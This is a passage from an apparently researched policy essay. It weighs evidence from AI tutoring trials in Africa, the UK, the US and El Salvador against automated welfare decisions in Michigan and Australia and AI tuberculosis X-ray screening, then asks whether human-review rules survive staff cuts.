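*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes Rori, which leads pupils through predefined maths lessons in a chat. In the trial of 1,035 Ghanaian pupils that Srinivasan and Twinomugisha cite, Rori raised maths scores by 0.26 SD in six months, and pupils behind their grade level gained most. The Sierra Leone result was the opposite, which may be because the tools are designed differently. Rori chooses the next step, whereas a pupil using Gemini has to say what is confusing, and the weakest pupils find that hardest. *Verified, not generated* (2026)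 similarly argues that AI should help strong university students most when students have to judge its output themselves. It also cites a trial in which an AI business adviser helped the more successful Kenyan entrepreneurs and hurt the less successful ones.

Average gains in the three African trials were between 0.23 and 0.26 SD. Older software without generative AI had already raised maths scores by 0.36 SD in Delhi and 0.21 SD in El Salvador. Pupils in Sierra Leone needed only about 15 hours with the newer tools, far fewer than the Salvadoran children spent with the older software. The tests differed too much for a precise comparison. AI may well teach faster per hour of use, but so far it has not produced much larger gains.

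### Practice that does not carry over to the exam

A chatbot will often do a pupil's homework if asked, which teaches the pupil nothing. In the Turkish trial, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, secondary pupils practised maths with one of two assistants based on GPT-4. One behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other, which teachers had helped to configure, guided pupils towards the answer. Both raised scores during practice. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) recounts that on a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain version did worse than pupils who had never had AI. The guiding version largely avoided this harm.

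The result matters especially for poor countries, because pupils whose schools provide no tutor can still use a free chatbot on a parent's phone, usually a plain one. A teacher in the room can notice when a pupil's answers are better than the pupil's understanding, but pupils working alone may well think they are learning because their practice is going well.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found less gloomy results in a supervised experiment with American undergraduates. Students studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, and then took tests unaided. Those with AI scored higher, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. Because students chose how to use it, this difference may partly reflect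 differences between the students themselves.

A tutor built for a particular course carries the same risk. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university, in which access to such a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Students with access also used the course's online system much less, and the academic losses seem to have been larger among those whose parents had not been to university. An earlier Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that, across the research as a whole, AI improves students' work while they have it but has mixed effects once they have to work without it.

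### Pupils who do not ask

Khanmigo, the AI tutor that the American non-profit Khan Academy added to its maths exercises, coaches pupils instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it for two years during existing daily remedial maths sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about the same as with Khan Academy practice without AI.

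This trial comes closer than any of the African ones to isolating what generative AI adds to older software. The AI added little or nothing, apparently because pupils seldom talked to it. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil sent a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, so pupils rarely used an AI tutor's great advantage over a recording, which is that it can respond to questions.

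In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a staffing comparison in schools. They randomly assigned young children in two American districts to use an AI reading tutor independently or with a human helper. More than 80% of the children came from poor families. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and older pupils in the other. They checked in with small groups, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading.

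Children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and those without a helper were to spend all of that time on the program. The company said that benefits usually begin at about 30 minutes of use a week. Children without a helper averaged 2 minutes a week in one district and 5 in the other, and nearly half never used the program. In the earlier formula, access was complete but use was about 4% and 9% of the plan. Helpers raised use by 1 minute a week in the first district and by more than 4 in the second, even though they spent half of each session on conversation. Children with helpers also read 71 to 80% more stories. Neither group's reading scores benefited, which is unsurprising at 3 to 10 minutes a week. Among children without a helper, weaker readers were less likely to use the tutor at all.

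Pupils in Sierra Leone were far more diligent, and 69% of them reached the 12-hour target. This is probably mainly because a teacher had put Gemini on the timetable, written the first prompt and walked around the room while pupils used it, though they may also have found the tablets more exciting. Reich's point that pupils work for people still holds for AI tutors that can talk.

### A tutor behind every message

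The UK trial kept a human between the AI and the pupil. It took place on Eedi, an online maths platform that British schools use in class, in May and June 2025. The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15 and came from five schools. When a pupil got the first question in a topic wrong, the platform provided either a written hint or a text chat. A second lottery decided whether each chat was with an expert tutor or with LearnLM. In the LearnLM chats, a tutor read every message before the pupil saw it, and could approve, edit or rewrite it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and Eedi, gives these results:

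| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point lead in the last row is the most interesting result because it measures how well pupils solved a new problem without help. It is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The safest conclusion is that LearnLM with a tutor checking it taught at least about as well as a tutor working alone.

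Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged, or 76.4% including those where they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji. The rest more often needed a tutor's judgment than a factual correction. Of the edits, 44% slowed down or cut short a line of questioning before the pupil lost patience, and about a fifth changed the tone. One tutor described LearnLM trying to probe an answer further when the child already understood it and wanted to leave.

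A quarter of messages sounds like a small share, but a conversation contains many messages. If each had an independent 74.4% chance of passing, a conversation of ten would need no correction only about one time in twenty:

0.744^10 ≈ 0.05

The edits were probably concentrated in difficult conversations, so more than one in twenty conversations would have gone through unedited. Even so, removing the checker would change many of the pupils' chats. The trial cannot show whether pupils would learn less as a result, because none of them used LearnLM unsupervised.

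The researchers also report only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all messages. They found these by having the tutors review the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any mistakes in messages that tutors approved unchanged. The true error rate may still be very low, but automation bias is a reason to worry that tutors missed some mistakes.

Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. This is what attracts a school with too few tutors, but it is also how a supplement to tutors turns into a replacement for them. A tutor who handles four chats instead of one has a quarter of the time for each message, and an employer may decide that it needs fewer tutors.

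Eedi has since started a larger trial. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) sets out the plan, which covers 1,200 pupils in ten schools over a full term and uses an independent maths test. This will measure lasting learning much better, but again no group will use the AI without supervision. According to Eedi's *Launched*, a human tutor reviews every message before it reaches the pupil.

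### Tutoring with no human at all

All five school trials kept the teacher. The design used in Sierra Leone made the teacher busier, and Google presents the result as help for teachers, "not by replacing teachers, but by augmenting their reach". Trials without a human teacher have mostly involved university students.

The best of them, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring among 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23. Each student took two practice versions of the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission, and those with a tutor had an hour of tutoring in between. The AI tutors were 13 general-purpose models with simple instructions, which planned the lesson, taught it by text and wrote the exercises without human involvement. The human tutors were experts who taught by video call.

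Students with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than students who had watched unrelated videos. Human tutors beat the AI tutors by 0.58 points on average, a gap too small to matter. One of the cheapest models matched the human tutors for about 7 cents a session, compared with a market rate of $75 for human tutoring. Several AI tutors did better than the human tutors in maths, though human tutors had an advantage in the verbal section.

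This is evidence for Gates's prediction about cheap expertise, because students learned about as much from an hour with a machine as from an hour with an expert, and the machine cost almost nothing. But the researchers excluded sessions in which students put in little effort, rushed their answers, kept switching to other windows or gave up. That was a sensible way to find out how well the models teach, but it also removed the problem that made the reading tutor fail in the American districts, where nearly half the children working alone never started. The students who remained, willing 20-year-olds who wanted better exam scores, were close to the best case for teaching by machine.

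Two other comparisons with human teaching had different results. Students in a Harvard physics course tried both a carefully designed AI tutor and a class with active discussion, and learned more in the short run from the tutor. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI maths tuition was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one tuition by a person, and that the AI struggled to give good feedback.

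The models in the school trials are all older than those now in use. Nigeria's pupils used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Google has replaced both of the Sierra Leone models. Models are improving quickly. Northcutt and colleagues note that one line of Gemini models went from 76% to 89% on a test of computer tasks between May and September 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes and judge better when to stop asking questions. It is less clear that they would get bored children to log in, which was the main difficulty in the Tennessee and reading trials.

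A direct test of replacement would run for at least a year in schools that are short of teachers, and compare pupils taught by an AI tutor and a monitor with pupils taught by a teacher without AI. The 2022 Salvadoran trial did something like this with older software, though only in extra lessons. Sierra Leone would be an obvious place to try it with AI, since qualified teachers are scarce there, especially in the countryside. Ministries that decide soon whether to use AI in place of teachers will not have this evidence.

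### El Salvador goes national

El Salvador is the clearest case of a government adopting AI tutoring quickly. Its World Bank-backed reform began with ten schools in 2024. It combines virtual tutors, tools for teachers and real-time tracking of pupils' progress, and aims to reach about 500,000 pupils, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). President Nayib Bukele says the programme has reached more than 1,000 schools and will cover every public school within 18 months (by about March 2028).

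The main evidence for the expansion comes from a pilot in 171 public schools that lasted a little over a year. In June 2026, 1,198 of their pupils took PISA for Schools, a test that lets individual schools compare their results with those of countries in the OECD's PISA survey. Bukele announced that the pupils' average scores in reading, maths and science were about the same as Germany's and Sweden's in 2022 (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). The World Bank also publicised the results but warned that they did not describe the whole school system.

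Bukele agreed with much of what critics said. Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, reports that he wrote in posts on 7 September: "We never claimed that these results represent the national average. They do not." The sample was not representative because officials had picked schools with basic infrastructure, an internet connection and a community willing to take part. Bukele also said the results could not be credited to AI tutors alone, since the pilot brought better infrastructure, teacher training and other support. Graterol, in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”*, adds new teaching methods to the list. Like the television reform of 1968, the package changes too much at once for a test score to show which part worked.

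The size of the claimed success is a further reason to doubt that the tutors explain it. In PISA 2022, Salvadoran pupils averaged 343 points in maths and German pupils 475, on a scale where one SD is about 100 points. Closing that gap would take a gain of 1.3 SD, five times the gain in Sierra Leone. The pilot schools very probably started well above the national average, and the announcement compared them with other countries rather than with their own scores a year earlier. The 1,198 pupils also average only seven per school, so it matters a great deal how they were chosen.

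The results of the national PISA 2025 survey were due on 8 September, the day after Bukele's posts. They describe a year when few schools had the tutors, so they can serve as a baseline for the expansion but cannot show whether it worked. The government could still measure the tutors' effect at little cost. It cannot reach every remaining school at once, so it could choose the order by lottery and test pupils in both the early and the late schools before the late ones get the tutors.

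Officially, the programme supplements ordinary classes with an AI tutor that sets exercises, answers questions and repeats explanations. According to Gómez Villegas (2026), in *El Salvador alcanza niveles educativos de Suecia y Alemania con 171 escuelas*, the government says it will spend more than $3 billion a year on education, over 8% of national income. A budget of that size could pay for both teachers and software.

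It is much less clear how the number of teachers has changed. Diario Co Latino's *Despidieron a miles de maestros experimentados, ahora el MINED busca a tutores* (2026) says that the Salvadoran state dismissed thousands of experienced teachers and is now recruiting in-person tutors from El Salvador and abroad. The newspaper, which is plainly hostile to the policy, calls this a deep contradiction. Its claim needs to be checked against official counts of teachers before and after the reform. Even if the number is right, the dismissals may have had nothing to do with AI. The new tutors may be monitors for classes taught by the software, or teachers under another name with weaker contracts. Their qualifications and pay would show which of these they are.

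It is also unclear which AI model the pilot schools used. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a partnership to bring its chatbot Grok to the country's public schools. In August 2026, Bukele replied to a post by Musk, promising "fantastic news" about Grok in schools (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). The reform started in 2024, so the first schools must have begun with something else. If the ministry changes models during the expansion, the June test scores will be evidence about a product pupils no longer use.

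### England's plan for disadvantaged pupils

England is less short of teachers than El Salvador, but its government also wants AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. In June 2026 it chose six British companies to help develop them (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026). Until 2024, the government paid for human tutoring through the National Tutoring Programme. AI tutors may therefore reach pupils who would have had a human tutor a few years earlier, although no minister has had to announce that software is replacing tutors.

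Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that researchers have told the government that the evidence for AI tutors is lacking. According to Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (2026), the tutors' professional body wants the government to consult tutors before the launch because it fears the tools will lack human oversight. The encouraging British results came from a trial in which a tutor read every message first, so they will no longer apply if the national version leaves that tutor out to save money.

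## From teaching to official decisions: benefits and health screening without the human

In the British trial of AI tutoring, the person who read each message before the pupil saw it was partly a teacher and partly a check on the machine. Benefits offices and clinics also employ people who do both jobs, and some governments have already taken them out. Anyone who uses the history of teaching machines to predict the results has to accept three premises:

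1. Other public services are short of staff in much the same way as schools.
2. Their budgets also reward replacing staff more than helping them.
3. The machine takes over the same kind of work, so losing the person has the same kind of effect.

If all three are true, governments will mostly leave posts unfilled instead of dismissing people. The public will gain where nobody was doing the work and lose where someone competent was doing it. Shortages and budgets look fairly similar outside schools, but the work is often different. Two welfare systems and one medical test show how much that difference matters.

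### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to run its unemployment insurance. MiDAS decided who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. It was designed to work "without human intervention", according to a state report cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

Much of the evidence of fraud came from spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on which weeks a person worked. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant seems to have hidden a job during seven weeks of real unemployment.

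The state later reviewed the accusations in two batches. The first held more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. In that batch, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The second held about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 reviewers had examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If they reversed the rest at the same rate, roughly 32,000 of 48,000 accusations, or two in three, failed review.

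A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the second batch's reversals, the agency had relied on averaged wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of those claimants may well have been overpaid, but the agency had accused them of fraud without knowing which weeks they had worked.

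The gap between 93% and 47.5% may not show the value of having a human involved, because the two batches may have held different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the accusations were wrong. A further 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. The staff had probably been looking mostly at the computer's own evidence, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

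The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after they began, and the public learned of the 93% figure only in December 2016. One reason for the delay is that many of the accused didn't know how to object. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8% of the fraud findings that did go to appeal survived. (People who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone would have been weak evidence about everyone else.)

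Michigan also had little financial reason to look for the errors. The fund that received penalties and interest from the accused grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. By then the state had repaid $5.4 million. It settled a class action for $20 million in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan.

These official figures cover accusations but not the number of investigators, so Michigan is good evidence about taking people out of a decision, but not about how many lost their jobs. Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud finding, contacting the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

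### Robodebt

Australia's government made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. Most of the figures here come from the commission's overview, as reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). All amounts are in Australian dollars.

For years the benefits agency had compared the income that claimants declared with what employers reported to the tax office. Each year officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files that seemed most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer contacted the claimant and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to give details. The agency could raise a debt only after these checks.

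Under the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, a mismatch between the earnings a claimant had reported and the total reported by their employer was enough to trigger a letter telling the claimant to explain it online. If they did not, or if they confirmed the employer's total without realising what would follow, the computer spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Where the average exceeded the amount a claimant could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, the computer raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

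Take a student who earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $300 (an invented rule, but of the usual kind), the computer finds an overpayment of

(800 − 300) × 0.5 × 13 = $3,250

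and adds a penalty of $325. The student owes nothing.

The planned savings depended on leaving the officers out. Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 as the largest part of a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, which officers would have needed 43 years to check at their usual pace. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 letters a week, the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

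The budget case for Robodebt closely resembles the one for television schools, since a computer can handle another 100,000 files for almost nothing and a team of officers can't. The shortage was less like the one in schools, because the government created most of it by deciding to pursue hundreds of thousands of small discrepancies. Staff losses did play a part. Carney's *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes the agency's staff as "drastically reduced in scale" and credits earlier automation with preventing worse errors as experienced officers left. But nobody had promised the public that officers would examine every mismatch, and the commission thought that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money.

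Unlike Michigan's errors, Australia's were obvious within months. By January 2017 newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the main welfare council had explained to the minister in writing why averaging produced errors. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The government nevertheless continued until November 2019. In 2020 it cancelled the debts based on averages and settled a class action (*Robodebt Royal Commission*, a 2024 summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator). By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It had wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them (InDaily, *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report*, 2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation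 Myrtleford* (2026), on six people referred by the royal commission, was published more than ten years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. That seems right, but officers would not have made averaging lawful, and a government determined to ignore its lawyers might have ignored its officers too. Officers would still have slowed the process. At 20,000 files a year, the same error would have reached far fewer people before the newspapers noticed it.

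Australia then hired people again. The minister for government services said the government had created thousands of permanent public service posts, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). The arrangement did not last, although it took a change of government and a public scandal to reverse it.

### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

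Tuberculosis screening is the best case for replacing a person with software outside schools. About 2.7 million of the 10.8 million people who fell ill with tuberculosis in 2023 were undiagnosed or unreported. Chest X-rays can pick out many of them early, but many poor countries have few radiologists to read the images. A 2021 WHO recommendation allows programmes to use software "in place of human readers" when screening people aged 15 and over.

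The software gives each X-ray a score for how abnormal it looks, and the programme chooses a threshold. Anyone who scores above it goes on to further testing. Two numbers describe how well this works. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. The WHO's experts looked at three products in three independent evaluations, which gave these ranges:

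| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software, screening the general population | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Human, screening the general population | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Software, sorting patients who came to a clinic | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Human, sorting patients who came to a clinic | 89–96% | 36–63% |
| WHO's target | over 90% | over 70% |

The software's sensitivity varies little because the evaluators set the threshold to give about 90%, so the useful comparison in the table is specificity. The specificity ranges for people and software overlap so much that the experts saw little difference. Neither people nor software reached the target in general screening. The experts rated the certainty of this evidence as low and made the recommendation conditional.

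Their reasoning, set out in the WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, was close to the economists' argument about village schools. The human readers in the studies were probably better than the ones patients would get, who are often general practitioners with no special training in radiology. The comparison may therefore understate the software's advantage. But the software the experts reviewed looked only for tuberculosis, whereas a radiologist might also notice a tumour.

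The WHO has since kept the recommendation, and in June 2025 it approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). It still does not recommend them for children under 15. People the software flags should have a confirming test, usually a laboratory test of sputum (the mucus they cough up), before starting treatment.

That second test matters more than the accuracy of the software. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer product on 1,439 South Africans from community screening programmes. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, the software cleared only 44.9% of people without the disease. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. The software would flag 90 of them, along with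 about 5,455 healthy people. Some 98% of its alarms would be false, a higher share than for Michigan's computer. But the healthy people it flags are not fined, and lose only the little time it takes to give a sputum sample.

The ten people it misses are the bigger worry, because they usually get no second test. A Ugandan study, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, notes that a lack of confirming tests among people with low scores weakens estimates of accuracy. Scott and colleagues also found that the software did worse with people who had HIV and people without symptoms, both among the groups a screening programme most needs to find.

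Budgets can affect screening results by influencing where the software's threshold is set. In Tondo, a district of Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières first set the threshold to match its on-site radiologists, who had been referring 35% of people for sputum tests. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how the team then raised the threshold twice, partly for operational reasons. After the second rise, referrals fell from 32.6% to under 25%, and the cases found fell from 4.9 to 4.2 for every 100 people screened. The people screened later may have been healthier. If not, the higher threshold saved tests but missed about seven patients for every thousand people screened.

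Scott and colleagues estimated the same trade-off in dollars. Testing everyone's sputum would cost $4,698 for each patient found and put on treatment, compared with $2,207 to $3,745 if only people flagged by the software were tested. But the cheaper method would find 40 to 59% of cases instead of 65%. In this comparison the software replaces laboratory tests, not radiologists, and a programme that could afford to test everyone would find more cases without it.

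An aid project used computer-aided detection software with portable X-ray machines in seven countries between late 2021 and late 2023. It screened more than 430,000 people and found almost 14,000 with tuberculosis, according to the Stop TB Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software*. Clinics would have found some of these patients later anyway. In Manila, where radiologists had been reading the X-rays, staff said the software let them screen more people but the change in their roles was hard at first, according to Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*.

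### Where a claimant is not like a pupil

The economists' case for teaching machines depends on a weak service being better than none. That is usually true of lessons, since a bad one mostly wastes time, but not of accusations. Before Robodebt, nobody had examined most of the mismatches, and that was far better for the people concerned than bad checks by a computer.

A little arithmetic helps to compare the cases. Let q be the share of flagged people about whom the machine is right, b the good it does by catching a real case, and h the harm it does by flagging someone wrongly. It does more good than harm if

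q × b > (1 − q) × h

Among the Michigan cases that the computer decided alone, q was about 0.07, so catching one fraud had to be worth more than 13 times the harm of one false accusation. In the tuberculosis example, q is 0.016, so finding one patient has to be worth more than about 61 unnecessary sputum tests. It almost certainly is, because tuberculosis is infectious and killed 1.23 million people in 2024. If clinics skipped the laboratory test and treated everyone the software flagged, h would be much larger and the answer might change.

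Pupils can also protect themselves by ignoring the machine. Children in the American reading trial who were bored with their AI tutor never logged in, which wasted the district's money but did them little harm. In Robodebt, people who did not respond could end up with a debt. Only about 40% of people responded in the 2015 pilots, and the others often failed to respond because the agency had written to an old address. By late January 2017 the agency had raised debts from averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. Claimants could not opt out, since the government could deduct the money from their benefits or tax refunds.

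Complaints did little to correct the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though tribunals overturned many of its decisions. Each ruling against the government cancelled only the debt in dispute. Carney estimates that outside review corrected 0.05% of Robodebt errors, or one in 2,000. Pupils seldom complain about bad lessons either, but a school can still learn of them from teachers, parents and exam results.

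Organised teachers slowed several of the earlier programmes, and in Mexico they won back part of the money that television had saved. According to Carney, welfare caseworkers in Ontario found ways around software that reduced their work to filling in menus, and regained much of their old discretion. Cuban's American teachers similarly adapted film and radio to their own purposes. But the caseworkers could do this only because they still handled the cases. Robodebt mostly bypassed the officers, who had orders to send callers back to the website. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the agency consult frontline staff about new programmes and give them better ways to report problems. In tuberculosis screening, resistance is weak because the places that most need the software have few radiologists to object.

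The most important difference is probably whether the person removed was doing the work or checking it. In the X-ray programmes, software takes over a reading that was never meant to be final, and a laboratory still checks it with different evidence. In Australia, computers had been finding mismatches for years before Robodebt, and officers checked what the mismatches meant. The scheme kept the cheap first step and removed the officers' check. Teaching falls somewhere between, since a television school loses the specialist teacher but keeps someone to monitor the class.

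When an agency stops paying staff to do a task, some of the work shifts to claimants. In Australia, they had to find payslips up to five years old, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In Britain, where most people have to claim the main benefit online, public libraries became makeshift crisis centres for people who could not manage the forms, according to Human Rights Watch. Schools also push work onto families, as the pandemic showed, but parents who can't help with schoolwork don't usually lose the money they need for rent, as benefit claimants can.

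### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab for the foundation Carnegie UK, identified 61 occasions when governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused automated decision systems. The study links the spread of such systems to pressure on public finances, which supports the premise about budgets.

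Governments drop these systems for various reasons. Michigan ended its automatic accusations amid criticism of their accuracy, and federal officials then rejected the averaging. Court cases ended Robodebt. Australia's disability insurance agency abandoned a chatbot called Nadia at the pilot stage because one wrong decision "may disrupt a person's ability to live a normal life", according to Carney. In July 2021 the same agency shelved a plan to score applicants and match each to one of 400 template budgets, after critics called it "robo-planning".

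Running costs did much to end school television in Niger, but they seem to have played little part in any of the four cases. A studio that nobody can afford eventually goes off the air, whereas software that raises debts is cheap to run and may bring in money, so it can carry on until an auditor, a court or a newspaper intervenes. That is a reason to expect bad decision systems to last longer than bad teaching machines.

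The figure of 61 is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many automated systems governments have started. Sixty-one failures would be most of 100 systems but about 1% of 5,000, and in the second case many more might be failing without anyone having checked. All the countries in the study have courts and newspapers that can force a government to stop using a system. Millions of poor families in India lost food rations because they could not meet digital identity requirements, according to Human Rights Watch, and fewer of them could afford a lawyer.

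Published studies probably make teaching machines look better than they are in ordinary use, because researchers mostly evaluate programmes that have a donor, working equipment and extra staff, like Niger's television pilot and the software trial in El Salvador. Hardly anyone studies what happens when a head teacher cannot fill a post and puts on a video, so the research probably also misses many cases where machines replace teachers. The well-known welfare cases may make automated decisions look worse than they usually are, because they became known by going wrong.

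Research on officials is also unevenly spread. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 case studies and concluded that software reduces officials' discretion most where decisions were already standardised, as in employment services, and less in welfare and the courts. Only two of the studies came from outside the rich world, one from China and one from Chile, and the courts and the police had one study each. The difference between standardised and complex work is plausible, but there is little evidence from the countries with the worst shortages.

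Even a perfect record would contain few waves. Radio, television, learning software, laptops and online courses make five, and none of them emptied schools of the teachers already there on a large scale. One old rule of thumb, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance that a pattern will hold once more after n successes in n trials at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With five waves, that is 6/7, or about 86%. But the waves were not independent. The same donors and consultants moved from one to the next, and Ivory Coast planned its television schools after studying those of El Salvador and American Samoa. If the five count as only two independent trials, the chance falls to 75%. The rule also treats AI as one more trial of the same kind, which Gates denies, and the five waves involved teachers, not benefits officers.

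Conditional predictions have more evidence behind them, because conditions vary within each wave. In the same wave, software failed in Gujarat and succeeded in El Salvador, and the two programs displaced different lessons. Michigan's computer and the X-ray software both raise mostly false alarms, but what happens after an alarm differs. These comparisons cover only a handful of places that researchers or reporters happened to examine. They support a forecast of which arrangements are likely to do harm much better than a forecast of how many jobs will disappear.

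## Whether rules requiring human review survive staff cuts

Governments that bring AI into benefits offices usually promise that a person will stay in charge. The promise matters because the automated systems in Michigan and Australia did most of their harm after officials had taken people out of the decision. But governments often make this promise while cutting the staff needed to keep it.

After staff cuts, a government may abolish human review, either openly or by letting software finish some cases alone. It may keep the review in name only, with a person approving every case but having too little time to find mistakes. Or it may keep a real review, in which reviewers can change the outcome. Abolition usually leaves some trace in a law or manual, but the other two can look the same on paper.

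### Minutes per case

Of the time, knowledge and authority that human oversight needs, staff cuts reduce time most directly. In this example, all the numbers are invented. An office uses software to draft 600 benefit decisions a day, and a careful review of one takes 20 minutes. The office has 40 reviewers, who each spend 360 minutes a day on reviews, so the time available per case is

40 × 360 / 600 = 24 minutes

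If the office loses 30% of its reviewers, 28 remain and the time falls to

28 × 360 / 600 = 16.8 minutes

The office used to have four minutes to spare on each case, enough to phone a claimant occasionally. It is now about three minutes short on each one. It has several ways to cope. The last row of the table assumes that 240 of the 600 drafts are refusals.

| After the cut, the office | Minutes per reviewed case | Decisions nobody has read | Added to the queue |
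|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every case faster | 16.8 | None | None |
| Gives every case 20 minutes and lets the rest wait | 20 | None | 96 a day |
| Gives 504 cases 20 minutes and releases the rest | 20 | 96 a day | None |
| Reviews only the refusals | 42 | 360 a day | None |

Making people wait preserves both the rule and the quality of the review, but after 20 working days 1,920 people are in the queue. A minister who has promised shorter queues will probably prefer faster reviews, because claimants and newspapers cannot tell a faster review from a more careful one.

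Reviewing only refusals breaks any rule that a person must approve everything, yet it may protect claimants best. A wrong refusal costs a family its income, while a wrong approval mostly costs the government money. (Claimants may still suffer if the government later demands the money back.)

Software that finds the relevant pages saves little time if reviewers search the file again to check its selection. Managers can argue that with this software a careful review might take 14 minutes instead of 20, so 28 reviewers would be enough. But to save that much time, reviewers would have to trust the software to find the right pages, which means they would stop checking one of the things most likely to go wrong.

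Managers may also overestimate how much staff time automation saves. The War Horse, an American non-profit newsroom, quotes Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, as saying that about 86% of the time a claim was pending was spent gathering and digesting evidence and then telling the veteran the result. That is calendar time, much of it presumably spent waiting for records to arrive. Software that shortens the wait does not give reviewers more time to examine the file.

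### People who check machines

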